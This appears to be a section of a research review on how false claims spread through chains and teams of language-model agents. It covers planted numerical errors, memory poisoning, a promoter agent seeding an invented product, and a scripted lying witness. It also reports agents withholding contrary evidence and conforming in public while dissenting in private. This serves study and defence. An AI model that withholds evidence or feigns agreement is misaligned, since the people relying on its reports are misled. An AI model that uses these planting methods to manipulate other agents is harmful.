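*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple theorem about teams in which $n$ agents each do a separate part of a task, each part is wrong with probability $p$, and one wrong part spoils the result. If errors are independent, the team fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$. With four agents and an error rate of 5 percent, the team fails 3.7 times as often as one agent does on one part. If a coordinator catches three out of four errors, the factor falls to 0.98. The paper compares its theorem with Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but their main comparison used teams of at most four agents, for which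 the theorem's factor is at most 4, so the theorem and those figures can't describe the same quantity.

Kim and colleagues found that the amplification factor had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for the other features of a team. The type of task mattered much more. Teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents can research regulations, filings and operations separately. On a planning task where each step depends on the previous one, coordinated teams scored 50.3 percent lower than single agents, and teams of independent agents scored 70 percent lower.

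The study's direct counts of errors are better evidence about false claims than its amplification factors. Self-contradictions appeared at a rate of 12.3 to 18.7 percent in single agents, 16.8 percent in independent teams, 11.5 percent in all-to-all discussions and 9.1 percent under a coordinator. The rate at which agents omitted information they needed from earlier steps was 15.8 to 25.2 percent in single agents and 8.3 percent under a coordinator. Agents that read one another's work therefore removed some errors, even though the same teams have amplification factors of 4.4 and 7.8. Numerical errors were harder to remove. They fell from at least 20.9 percent in single agents to 18.3 percent in both kinds of team, but rose to 26.4 percent in teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages, where agents passed rounding errors to one another.

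## Experiments on chains of agents: what happens to a claim as it is passed on

The two unknowns in the repair rule for a chain of agents are how often an agent makes a correct claim wrong and how often it corrects a wrong one. Experimenters can estimate both by saving every agent's output and tracking each claim from one output to the next. The results depend heavily on whether later agents have any way of knowing the right answer other than from the text they receive.

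### A wrong figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar built their researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They took 140 questions with exact numerical answers from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about companies' official filings. After the researcher answered each question, a program changed two or three numbers in its output, for a total of 346 changes. It moved dollar amounts up or down by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other three agents then worked from the altered text.

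The false figure for Boeing's costs shows how much more a checker needs at each step.

| Agent | What its output contains | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs of $71.2 billion | The filing for that year |
| Analyst | A rise of 8.3 percent | Figures for two years, and the calculation |
| Writer | "Significant cost headwinds" caused by supply chain disruptions | All of that, plus evidence of why costs changed |
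| Reviewer | Approval of the reasoning | The same, and the reviewer has none of it |

Anyone with the filing can refute the first claim in a minute. If the growth rate turns out to be wrong, the checker still has to find out which year's figure caused the error. "Significant headwinds" isn't a number at all, so there is nothing in the filing to compare it with. The writer's sentence in this example does still contain the 71.2 billion, and a reader with the filing could catch it there. The error becomes uncheckable only once somebody cuts the number and keeps the headwinds. (The example also breaks the stated rules for planted errors, because 71.2 is only 12.8 percent above the true 63.1.)

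Singh and Pawar checked each agent's output for the planted errors in two ways. GPT-4o audited the output without any documents and flagged whatever seemed suspicious. A simple program compared the numbers with the reference answers and with the researcher's original output.

| Output examined | Model judge | Program with the answers | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
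| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors in the final output, or 23.7 percent. Nearly all of the decline happened when the analyst calculated and the writer wrote. The reviewer's step made little difference.

Singh and Pawar say these 82 errors survived undetected, but an error that had dropped out of the text would also count as undetected. A program that is given the right answers should find almost any wrong number still in the text, so the fall in its detection rate from 91.9 to 67.1 percent suggests that many of the planted numbers had gone.

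The overlap between the two methods' misses supports the same conclusion. In the researcher's output, the judge missed 28.0 percent of the errors and the program missed 8.1 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss $0.280 \times 0.081$, or 2.3 percent, which is the share that both did miss. The same calculation for the final output gives 16.2 percent, but both missed 23.7 percent. Numbers that were no longer in the text would explain the excess, because neither method could find them. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on another model without any checks, only 60.7 percent of the planted numbers were still present at the end.

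A number that disappears may leave a false conclusion, such as the cost headwinds, or nothing. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, so 23.7 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of planted errors that did damage that neither method detected.

### What a reviewer can notice without the sources

Singh and Pawar tested whether a stronger judge could make up for the missing documents. They used the researcher's output, where the false numbers are easiest to spot because no agent has calculated with them yet. The table shows the share of planted errors that each of five models flagged.

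| Model | All errors | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

False percentages often look wrong on their face, but a cost of 71.2 billion dollars for Boeing is as believable as 63.1 billion. Singh and Pawar conclude that there is a limit to how many errors a judge can catch without sources, however good the judge is. That must be true of figures a model has never seen, but large models were probably trained on the accounts of large companies, and part of Qwen's lead may come from remembering them. Singh and Pawar estimate that even Qwen would catch only 60 to 65 percent of the errors in the final report, a projection from the decline they measured with GPT-4o.

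The paper does not report how often the judges flagged correct numbers. A judge that flagged every number would have caught all 346 errors, but its warnings would have been useless. A designer therefore can't determine from the detection rates alone whether the warnings are worth acting on.

Real errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones. A figure copied from the wrong year's column will often be within a few percent of the right one, and Singh and Pawar did not test shifts below 5 percent. But they made the reviewer's task harder by withholding the filings. A designer can give the reviewer access to them, or check the numbers before the analyst uses them.

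### Fewer unsupported claims, and lower accuracy

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that the models made on their own. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote a new version of the answer.

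The researchers split each answer into single factual claims and compared these with a list of reference facts. They combined the result with a language model's judgement into a "hallucination score" between 0 and 1. The score is an index, not the share of claims that are false, because the formula for comparing claims with the reference facts gives even a perfect match a score above zero.

In the chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, although it should have risen if the agents were only removing errors. To find out why, Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next.

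| What happened to the claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deleting or weakening claims can reduce the share of claims that are unsupported but also reduce agreement with the reference facts. Suppose there are ten reference facts on a topic. The first agent states eight of them and adds four unsupported claims, so a third of its twelve claims are unsupported. The next agent cuts three of the unsupported claims and one of the true ones. Now only one claim in eight is unsupported, but the answer agrees with seven of the reference facts instead of eight. Most readers would prefer the second answer, but it would be worse for an agent that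 needed the missing fact.

A second reason for the slip in accuracy is the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama's exactly matches the average for third agents, so in the main runs GPT-5.3 seems always to have come first and Llama always third. The figures therefore compare different models as well as different positions. Jamshidi and colleagues also ran all six possible orders. Final accuracy was about 0.77 when Llama came last and 0.79 when GPT-5.3 came last, the same as when GPT-5.3 answered first. So the loss of accuracy seems to depend mostly on which model writes the final version.

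The fall in the hallucination score is better supported. The score was 0.42 when GPT-5.3 came first in the chain and about 0.33 when it came last. This drop is more than half of the improvement found in the chains that ended with Llama, and it can't come from a change of model. Reading an earlier draft apparently helps a model write a better one.

Across the four kinds of false claim in the table, the next agent corrected roughly 42 percent. Under the repair rule, a rate like that keeps even a long chain mostly right. A model that knows what photosynthesis is can recognise a mistake about it in another agent's text. The results by topic fit this explanation, since answers about photosynthesis averaged 0.91 in accuracy and answers about black holes 0.59. The analyst in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had no comparable chance to catch an error, because it saw neither the question's sources nor an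 unaltered version of the number.

### Rewording a claim that nobody can check

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied claims that the agents could not correct. They used statements from FEVER, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, that had too little evidence to be judged true or false. Each of five agents in a chain received only the previous agent's text and wrote a short summary of it for the next. An ideal chain would have delivered the statement unchanged.

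A classifier then compared each summary with the original statement and counted the two as having the same meaning if each followed from the other. The classifier also estimated what share of the facts in each summary had no basis in the original. Cao and Dou ran one chain for each of five small open models, with the same model at every stage, and one chain that combined all five.

| After agent | One model: same meaning | One model: unsupported additions | Five models: same meaning | Five models: unsupported additions |
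|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 20.7% | 93.5% (Qwen3 8B) | 6.0% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 25.8% | 90.3% (Gemma 3 4B) | 7.1% |
| 3 | 65.8% | 28.5% | 79.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 14.8% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 30.1% | 41.6% (Mistral 7B) | 46.6% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 31.1% | 31.3% (Granite 3.3 8B) | 59.0% |

When one model did all five rewordings, the first changed the meaning of a quarter of the statements, and the other four together changed only another 12 percent. Once a model has put a sentence into its own words, it seems less likely to alter it again.

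The chain of five models ended with less than a third of the statements intact, and a fifth of its final summaries contradicted the original. Cao and Dou always used the same order, so this result doesn't establish that mixing models is harmful. More than half of the total loss came at the fourth stage, which used Mistral. Mistral may handle such statements badly in any position, or it may have done badly because of the wording that the first three models had produced. A few runs with Mistral in first place would help to settle this.

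These percentages measure changes in meaning, not truth. Nobody knows whether the original statements are true, so a summary that contradicts one of them may be correct. The additions are a clearer failure, because each is a new claim that an agent made without knowing whether it was true, which is bullshit in Caminada's sense. The instructions may have encouraged these additions, since Cao and Dou asked every agent for a "verified" summary but gave it nothing to verify the statement with. The models tested, with four to eight billion parameters, are also far weaker than those companies now use for demanding work, though many cheap pipelines run on small models. In a parallel set of runs, far fewer statements changed when each was passed on with a record of its source and status.

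### Claims that come back from memory

In a strict chain, each agent receives a claim once, but an agent with long-term memory can retrieve its own claim weeks later, after it has lost track of where the claim came from. Memory thus adds the kind of loop that lets a false claim persist after the first pass through the chain.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in the third turn of a conversation between a simulated user and an assistant with a memory, then followed it for twelve more turns. They compared each conversation with a copy in which the assistant had given the correct answer. One turn later, the error appeared in the assistant's ordinary answers more often in the conversations where it had been planted than in the copies, by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. By the twelfth turn, the difference had shrunk to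 4 and 7 points.

The error had become less visible, but it stayed longer in the stored memory, and the assistant could still repeat it when asked directly about the fact. Much of the apparent recovery came from the conversation moving on to other subjects. Xiao and colleagues also separated two routes by which the error could return, the assistant's memory and the user's follow-up questions. Restoring the correct memory removed 70 percent of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 28 percent, and doing both removed 98 percent. Both models had seven billion parameters, and the researchers counted only cases in which the memory had stored the error, about 85 percent of those they tried.

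How long an error lasts depends on how the memory works. The error gradually faded when the assistant rewrote its memory as a running summary after each turn, but stayed when the assistant stored each exchange as a separate entry. However, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeated rewriting also damages correct memories, and that agents did better when they could keep the original records. Rewriting removes true claims as well as false ones, as it did in the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues.

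An altered memory record misleads an agent much less often when the agent has other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this on a small scale with an open model that handles both text and images. Altering a stored value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the memory held nothing else on the subject, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. The altered record was cited in 97 percent of the wrong answers. A citation to the agent's own memory therefore shows where a claim was stored, but is no reason to believe it.

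Stored errors can also produce new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that use records of their past tasks as examples. If a record is flawed, the agent may repeat the flaw and save the new attempt, which becomes an example for later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same loop for general rules that an agent draws from experience, but adds that the errors need not grow.

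A false claim from other agents sometimes has less influence on a model once the claim is stored in memory. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, first questioned each model on its own, then had a group of agents argue for a wrong answer. During the discussion, GPT-5 abandoned 27.4 percent of the answers it had originally gotten right. When it condensed the discussion into a memory and answered again using only that memory, the share fell to 3.0 percent. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 61.7 to 85.1 percent. GPT-5 may have relied on its training once the group's arguments were no longer in its context, while the weaker model may have treated its own summary as fact.

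### False claims in a shared archive

Xu and colleagues named their subject after the "Mandela effect", a false memory shared by many people. The name comes from people who remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, looked for the same effect in a network of six agents that could also publish.

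One of the six agents was told to promote an invented claim, for example that the company Xiaomi had released a fitness band called the Rowan. The other five judged the claim freely. In each of ten rounds, they searched a small simulated web, read their neighbours' messages and their own private notes, and accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round.

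Without any of this, the models that Yu and colleagues tested accepted between 0 and 9.1 percent of the claims, partly because the researchers had discarded claims that a small model believed unprompted. After ten rounds, acceptance was between 33.7 and 96.0 percent, depending on the model and on which agents could communicate with each other. Averaged over three network layouts, Claude Opus 5 accepted 40 percent, GPT-5.5 50 percent and Qwen3-32B 94.5 percent. Some of this acceptance is reasonable, since an agent that finds an article about a new fitness band has little reason to doubt it. But four Qwen models also accepted 82 percent of the claims that were logically or physically impossible.

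When Yu and colleagues removed the promoter after the first rounds, acceptance stayed within one percentage point of its earlier level in the two small models they tested this way. The false belief persisted mainly through published articles rather than private memory. Qwen3-8B accepted 85.0 percent of the claims with only web search, 27.5 percent with only conversation, and 6.6 percent with only its own notes.

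One of the GPT-5.5 agents shows how this can happen. In the first round, its search returned one article about the Rowan and two pages about other Xiaomi bands. It noted that only one source made the claim and answered "uncertain". In the second round, all three results were about the Rowan. The promoter had written one, and the other two came from agents that already believed the promoter. The agent accepted the claim and published its own article. It had counted one report three times, like the coordinator with five matching answers.

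The promoter's own articles were enough to persuade weaker models, even without other agents repeating the claims. When Yu and colleagues stopped the other agents from publishing, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell only from 84.4 to 83.1 percent. The promoter's skill seems to matter more than repetition. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47 percent of the claims when another copy of Opus 5 promoted them in an all-to-all network, but only 10 percent of a smaller sample when the promoter was Qwen3-8B.

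The false beliefs also affected later decisions. After the last round, Yu and colleagues asked each agent for three recommendations in the relevant category, such as three fitness bands. Qwen3-32B included the nonexistent item in 76 percent of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent. When Opus 5 included the item, it usually listed it first.

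## Experiments on teams with divided evidence: one false report among honest agents

No agent in Yu and colleagues' network could establish that the Rowan fitness band did not exist. In other teams, the members together have enough evidence to settle a question, but no member has enough alone. Psychologists call this a hidden profile when the facts everyone shares favour the wrong answer. Stasser and Titus (1985) argued in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* that groups of people handle such problems badly because they mostly discuss information they already share and information that supports the choice they already prefer.

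*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two candidates, A and B. All three know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses.

| | What each judge knows | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

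Every judge starts out preferring B, although A is much better. Suppose each judge has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that all three know then has a 78 percent chance of coming up ($1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$), compared with 40 percent for a fact that only one knows. On average, the judges will hear about 2.4 of A's six strengths and 2.4 of its three weaknesses, so A looks mediocre even to an unbiased listener. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to make the best choice when the facts were split than when everyone had all of them.

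### Honest agents that leave out the decisive fact

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

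- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road. None of the four facts means much alone, so an agent has to mention its own fact without knowing why it matters.

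Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also gave three of the problems to groups of people.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

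The agents reasoned better than the people when they had all the facts, but gained less from discussion. To find out where they failed, Li and colleagues had a program add everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the problems, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, so the agents could combine the facts once they were stated. Telling the agents to share everything worked much less well, with 46.7 percent accuracy on the three problems in the table. Accuracy on the 18 problems reached 80 percent when each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong.

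Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven. Team size may not be the only cause of the difference, because the teams of seven worked on only five problems, which Li and colleagues had written separately.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that models that reason before answering tended to disclose evidence that supported their own answer and withhold contrary evidence. Their teams gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off. This selective disclosure has the same effect as Caminada's deception by true statements, though nothing suggests that the agents meant to mislead anyone. Agents also sometimes joined the majority in public but gave a different answer when the researchers asked them privately. If the private answer counts as a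 belief, which Mansuri and colleagues do not claim, the public answer is not sincere under Sakama and colleagues' definition, even though nobody told the agents to lie.

Listeners also contribute to the problem. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that a model gave facts more weight when a label showed that more members had them, although being widely known does not make a fact truer.

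Newer models can do much better. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options in cases such as hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random choice would have been right half the time, so discussion mostly failed to correct the misleading impression given by the shared facts. Performance did not rise steadily with model intelligence, although Anthropic describes it as rising. Opus 4.8 did about as badly as the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, at 17 to 18 percent, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese report on the study.

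### The turnip and the false witness

Teams thus lose a good deal of accuracy even when every agent is honest. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more they lose when one agent lies. The study used 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place, and gave each of five agents one character's view. The agents had to work out where the object ended up. All five ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Each team did every story twice, once with all agents honest and once with a key witness lying, for 360 runs of each kind.

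In one story, Amelia moves a turnip from the green pantry to the blue box, Hannah moves it to the green bottle, and Lucas puts it back in the green pantry, where it stays.

| Agent | What the agent saw | Where the agent last saw the turnip |
|---|---|---|
| Amelia | Her own move | Blue box |
| Ella | The turnip in the pantry at the start, then Amelia's move | Blue box |
| Mason | The turnip in the pantry at the start and, later, Hannah's move | Green bottle |
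| Lucas | His own move | Green pantry |
| Hannah | Her own move, then Lucas's | Green pantry |

Nobody saw all three moves, and Lucas cannot be sure that his was the last. But the agents can link the moves, because each move starts where another ended. The moves form a circle, so the agents also need to know that the turnip began in the pantry, which Ella and Mason saw. The agents do not need Hannah's account, since Mason saw her move and Lucas made the final one.

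When Hannah lies, she describes both moves correctly and then adds that the turnip went back to the green bottle. In other stories, the liar claims to have watched for longer than she did, or presents a true but old report as current. Yan and colleagues told all the agents that at most one of them might be unreliable. Each agent answered privately on its own evidence, again after reading everyone's testimony, and once more after each of three rounds of discussion. Agents could answer "unknown" if the evidence did not settle the question. The table shows the four other agents' final answers, counting three votes out of four as a majority.

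| Final result | Everyone honest | One witness lying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for some other location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Grok-4.5 did best of the three models when everyone was honest and worst when one witness lied, losing 79 percentage points. A team that pools evidence efficiently will do the same with false evidence. Yan and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning before each answer, so agents that reason more might do better.

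### What to believe when two witnesses disagree

Based on what Hannah and Lucas tell Amelia, the turnip is in the pantry if Hannah is the unreliable witness and in the bottle if she is reliable. Yan and colleagues used a program to check that exactly two such accounts fit the testimony in every story with a liar. Without a reason to trust one witness more than the other, Amelia should regard the two locations as equally likely.

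Mason's report that he last saw the turnip in the bottle should leave Amelia's odds unchanged, although it seems to break the tie. The turnip passed through the bottle in both accounts, so he would have seen the same thing whether or not Hannah was lying, and the likelihood ratio of his report is 1.

"Unknown" is therefore a justified answer, and the instructions told agents to give it when the evidence allowed two locations. That answer counts as a failure in the fall from 72.5 to 14.2 percent. The share of teams that agreed on the liar's location is a better measure of damage, and it rose by 39 percentage points, about two-thirds of the fall. The other third corresponds to a rise in teams that reached no consensus. Not all of those teams showed justified doubt, since some split two against two with every member sure of its answer.

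By the same standard, the 51 runs that ended with a majority for the true location are doubtful successes. If the testimony could not show which of the two accounts was true, those teams' answer was correct but unfounded, like that of the agent that writes the correct cost figure without opening the filing. Lucas is a partial exception, because he knows that his own testimony is honest.

In the turnip story, the false answer is even defensible. Lucas reports that he put the turnip in the pantry, but it could have been moved again later. Unless Hannah says that one of the others moved it, an agent can believe all five witnesses and conclude that the turnip is in the bottle. To reach the true answer, the agent has to suppose that somebody is lying. This may be why invented moves did the most harm of the three kinds of lie. When the liar only claimed to have watched for longer, the object's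 last move was left unexplained, and teams mostly failed to reach a consensus. Teams reached the true answer most often when the liar had misdated an old report.

The experiment therefore shows clearly that one false report can lead a team to the wrong decision. It is much weaker evidence that the honest agents reasoned badly, because in some stories a careful reasoner with no reason to suspect Hannah would also have chosen the bottle.

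### How the false report spread

Before they read any testimony, the agents answered "unknown" more than 75 percent of the time, and no team had a majority for the true answer. Most of the effect appeared as soon as they read it. The post-testimony percentages in this table are calculated from the final percentages and the changes that Yan and colleagues report.

| | After reading the testimony | After three rounds of discussion |
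|---|---|---|
| True majority, everyone honest | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| True majority, one witness lying | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| False majority, one witness lying | 27.5% | 43.3% |

The gap in true majorities was already 49 percentage points before any discussion, about 85 percent of its final size. Discussion added little to that gap, but it led many undecided teams to agree on the wrong place. A system that has to choose between acting and asking for more information would be harmed most at this stage, because it could mistake a false majority for a reason to act.

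Yan and colleagues also examined which testimony the other three agents relied on in their public statements, leaving out the liar and the honest witness to the last move (Hannah and Lucas in the turnip story). The three agents mentioned the two testimonies about equally often, but 70.7 percent of their statements endorsed the location the liar gave, and 25.4 percent endorsed the location the honest witness gave.

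This comparison makes lying look more persuasive than it was. When the key witness told the truth, about 61 percent of statements endorsed her location, so lying raised that share by only 9 points. Much of the 45-point difference between the two witnesses in the same runs arises because a statement can endorse only one location. Just 4 percent of statements endorsed neither witness's location, although 42 percent of runs ended without a consensus, so agents seem to have committed themselves more firmly in public than in their private votes.

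The researchers also counted the steps between each statement and the original testimony. An agent that cites Hannah is one step away, and one that cites somebody who cited Hannah is two. By the third round, statements that drew only on the false testimony were 2.66 steps away on average, and those that drew only on the true one were 1.33. The false claim also spread more often to agents that had relied on the other testimony. Of the agents that cited only the true testimony in the first round, 83 percent had taken up the false one by the second, while 38 percent of those that cited only the false testimony had taken up the true one.

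By the third round, 58 percent of the agents cited both testimonies, but even among these agents, fewer than 45 percent voted for the truth. The two accounts were about equally well supported, so agents choosing between them at random would have been right about as often.

### When the liar leaves

A liar who stays in the discussion can keep repeating the lie, answer objections and exploit other agents' uncertainty. To find out how much this matters, Yan and colleagues repeated the stories with GPT-5.5 and removed the key witness after the testimony. She left true testimony in one version, false testimony in another, and a placeholder with no information in a third.

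When the placeholder replaced the witness's testimony, the other four agents reached a true majority in 93 of 120 stories, about as often as when she testified truthfully. When she testified falsely, they did so in only 37. This fits the earlier calculation about guessing servers, in which an agent that admitted ignorance was more useful than one that answered anyway. It also rules out lack of evidence as the reason the honest agents failed.

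The outcome was nearly the same as when the liar stayed. Her staying mainly led other agents to bring up the false testimony more often. In the final round without her, they still referred to it in 273 statements, and in 197 of those they endorsed the location she had named.

Yan and colleagues kept all the testimony on a public board and included the board in every agent's prompt at every round, so the liar's statement was still in the prompts after the liar left. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the lie survived only because the other agents repeated it. A version that also removed the liar's testimony from the board would show whether the honest agents had adopted the claim, as the believers in the Rowan seem to have done when they published their own articles.

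Yan and colleagues then added three observers, agents that could read only the testimony and the discussion, not the story. When the observers read finished discussions, they reached a majority for the truth in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants, but a majority for the liar's location in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. When the observers spoke after each round, false majorities in the whole group fell by 90 percent, but true majorities also became rarer.

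Part of that fall may come from the number of votes needed. Not counting the liar, the whole group had seven members and needed four votes for a majority. The observers rarely endorsed either account, and if all three voted "unknown", the four participants would all have had to agree. Yan and colleagues accurately describe the observers as cautious rather than corrective, but this is not much of a criticism, because the observers had only the public record. If that record supported two locations equally well, they could have added true majorities only by luck. When an error would have serious consequences, an agent that lacks first-hand evidence and says "we can't tell" may be worth having.

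### Agents misled by what they have read

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues studied teams in which nobody intends to deceive, but some agents have read a false passage and treat it as part of the task. Three agents debated questions about common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgement. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

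A false passage on the subject of the question reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Passages about something else, or with no real content, usually changed accuracy by at most 6 points. It mattered little whether the false passage read like a rumour, a hoax or plain propaganda.

A team with one misinformed member still did fairly well. The others could have corrected the mistake through debate, or they could simply have outvoted the misinformed member. Suppose that an agent is right 85 percent of the time without the false passage and 30 percent of the time with it. If two agents without the passage and one with it vote without any contact, the majority is right 80 percent of the time. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of false passages.

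With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a plain vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debaters voted on the final answer, even though it used roughly ten times as much text. When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate usually beat the vote, by up to 24 points, but Llama's debates did so only on the moral questions and, when all three agents had read the passage, on the factual ones. A plain vote cannot correct a misinformed majority, whereas agents in a debate can at least notice that an argument is weak. Teams whose members had all read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

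Becker and colleagues also found that misinformed agents were not unusually persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, it switched to the other's answer no more often if that agent was misinformed than if it was uninformed. The misinformed agent disagreed with others more often, so it had more chances to change another agent's answer.

| | Misinformed agent | Uninformed agent |
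|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which it disagrees with a given colleague | 50–93% | 7–39% |
| Switches towards its answer per debate | 0.17–0.53 | 0.03–0.15 |

Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in a round (24 to 62 percent of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17 percent). Honest majorities mostly won by outvoting the misinformed agent rather than changing its answer. In teams of five, only 10 to 36 percent of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

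These results probably differ from Yan and colleagues' because the listeners know different things. An uninformed agent in Becker and colleagues' debates can often answer the question from its training, so it can compare the false passage with what it already knows. Amelia can compare Hannah's report only with Lucas's. In the experiments on chains, agents could likewise check claims about photosynthesis against their training more easily than claims about Boeing's costs.

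These effects are near the upper end of what one should expect, because Becker and colleagues used in the debates only the false passages that two other models had judged to be misleading in the intended way. On the common-sense and moral questions, these passages reduced a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the false passages they excluded.

When every agent had read the false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and up to 28 points when the last speaker's answer decided the result. The warning did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never helped, and it made two of the models' moral judgements worse by 7 to 8 points. This agent spoke only after the debaters had stated their final answers, which may have been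 too late.

### Scepticism and openness

Anthropic also ran a test in which the listening agent could in principle identify the liar. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of several routes to take, and could learn about the world only from four scripted scouts. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent.

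An attentive listener in this setup can work out who is lying, because over many decisions the liar's reports come to contradict those of two other scouts. Amelia never gets this kind of evidence in the turnip story. A listener that has it and keeps trusting the false scout is making an error of reasoning.

Such a listener needs more scepticism, whereas an agent facing a hidden profile needs to be more willing to let one colleague's unfamiliar fact outweigh what everybody else seems to agree on. Anthropic concludes that simply making models more or less sceptical would fix one failure and worsen the other. Hannah's lie illustrates the difficulty, because in it she is the only witness to a late event that overturns the apparent answer. To the rest of the team, she looks exactly like an honest member with the decisive fact in a hidden profile.

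The trade-off varies in severity. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so one model can improve in both respects. Becker and colleagues' warning also made agents more sceptical with no measurable drawback, but those agents could rely on their own knowledge. In a hidden profile, an agent that discounts its colleagues has no other source for the information they hold. Anthropic argues that people manage the problem with institutions, such as reputations and courts, that make trust depend on the speaker and the circumstances. Agents usually have no record of how reliable the others have been when they meet.

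### Witnesses who merely do not know

Hannah and the false scout both follow a script, as liars do in most experiments of this kind. A script lets researchers compare the same team with and without the lie. But agents that assert things without knowing whether they are true may be far more common than agents that lie, and results from experiments with liars may not apply to them.

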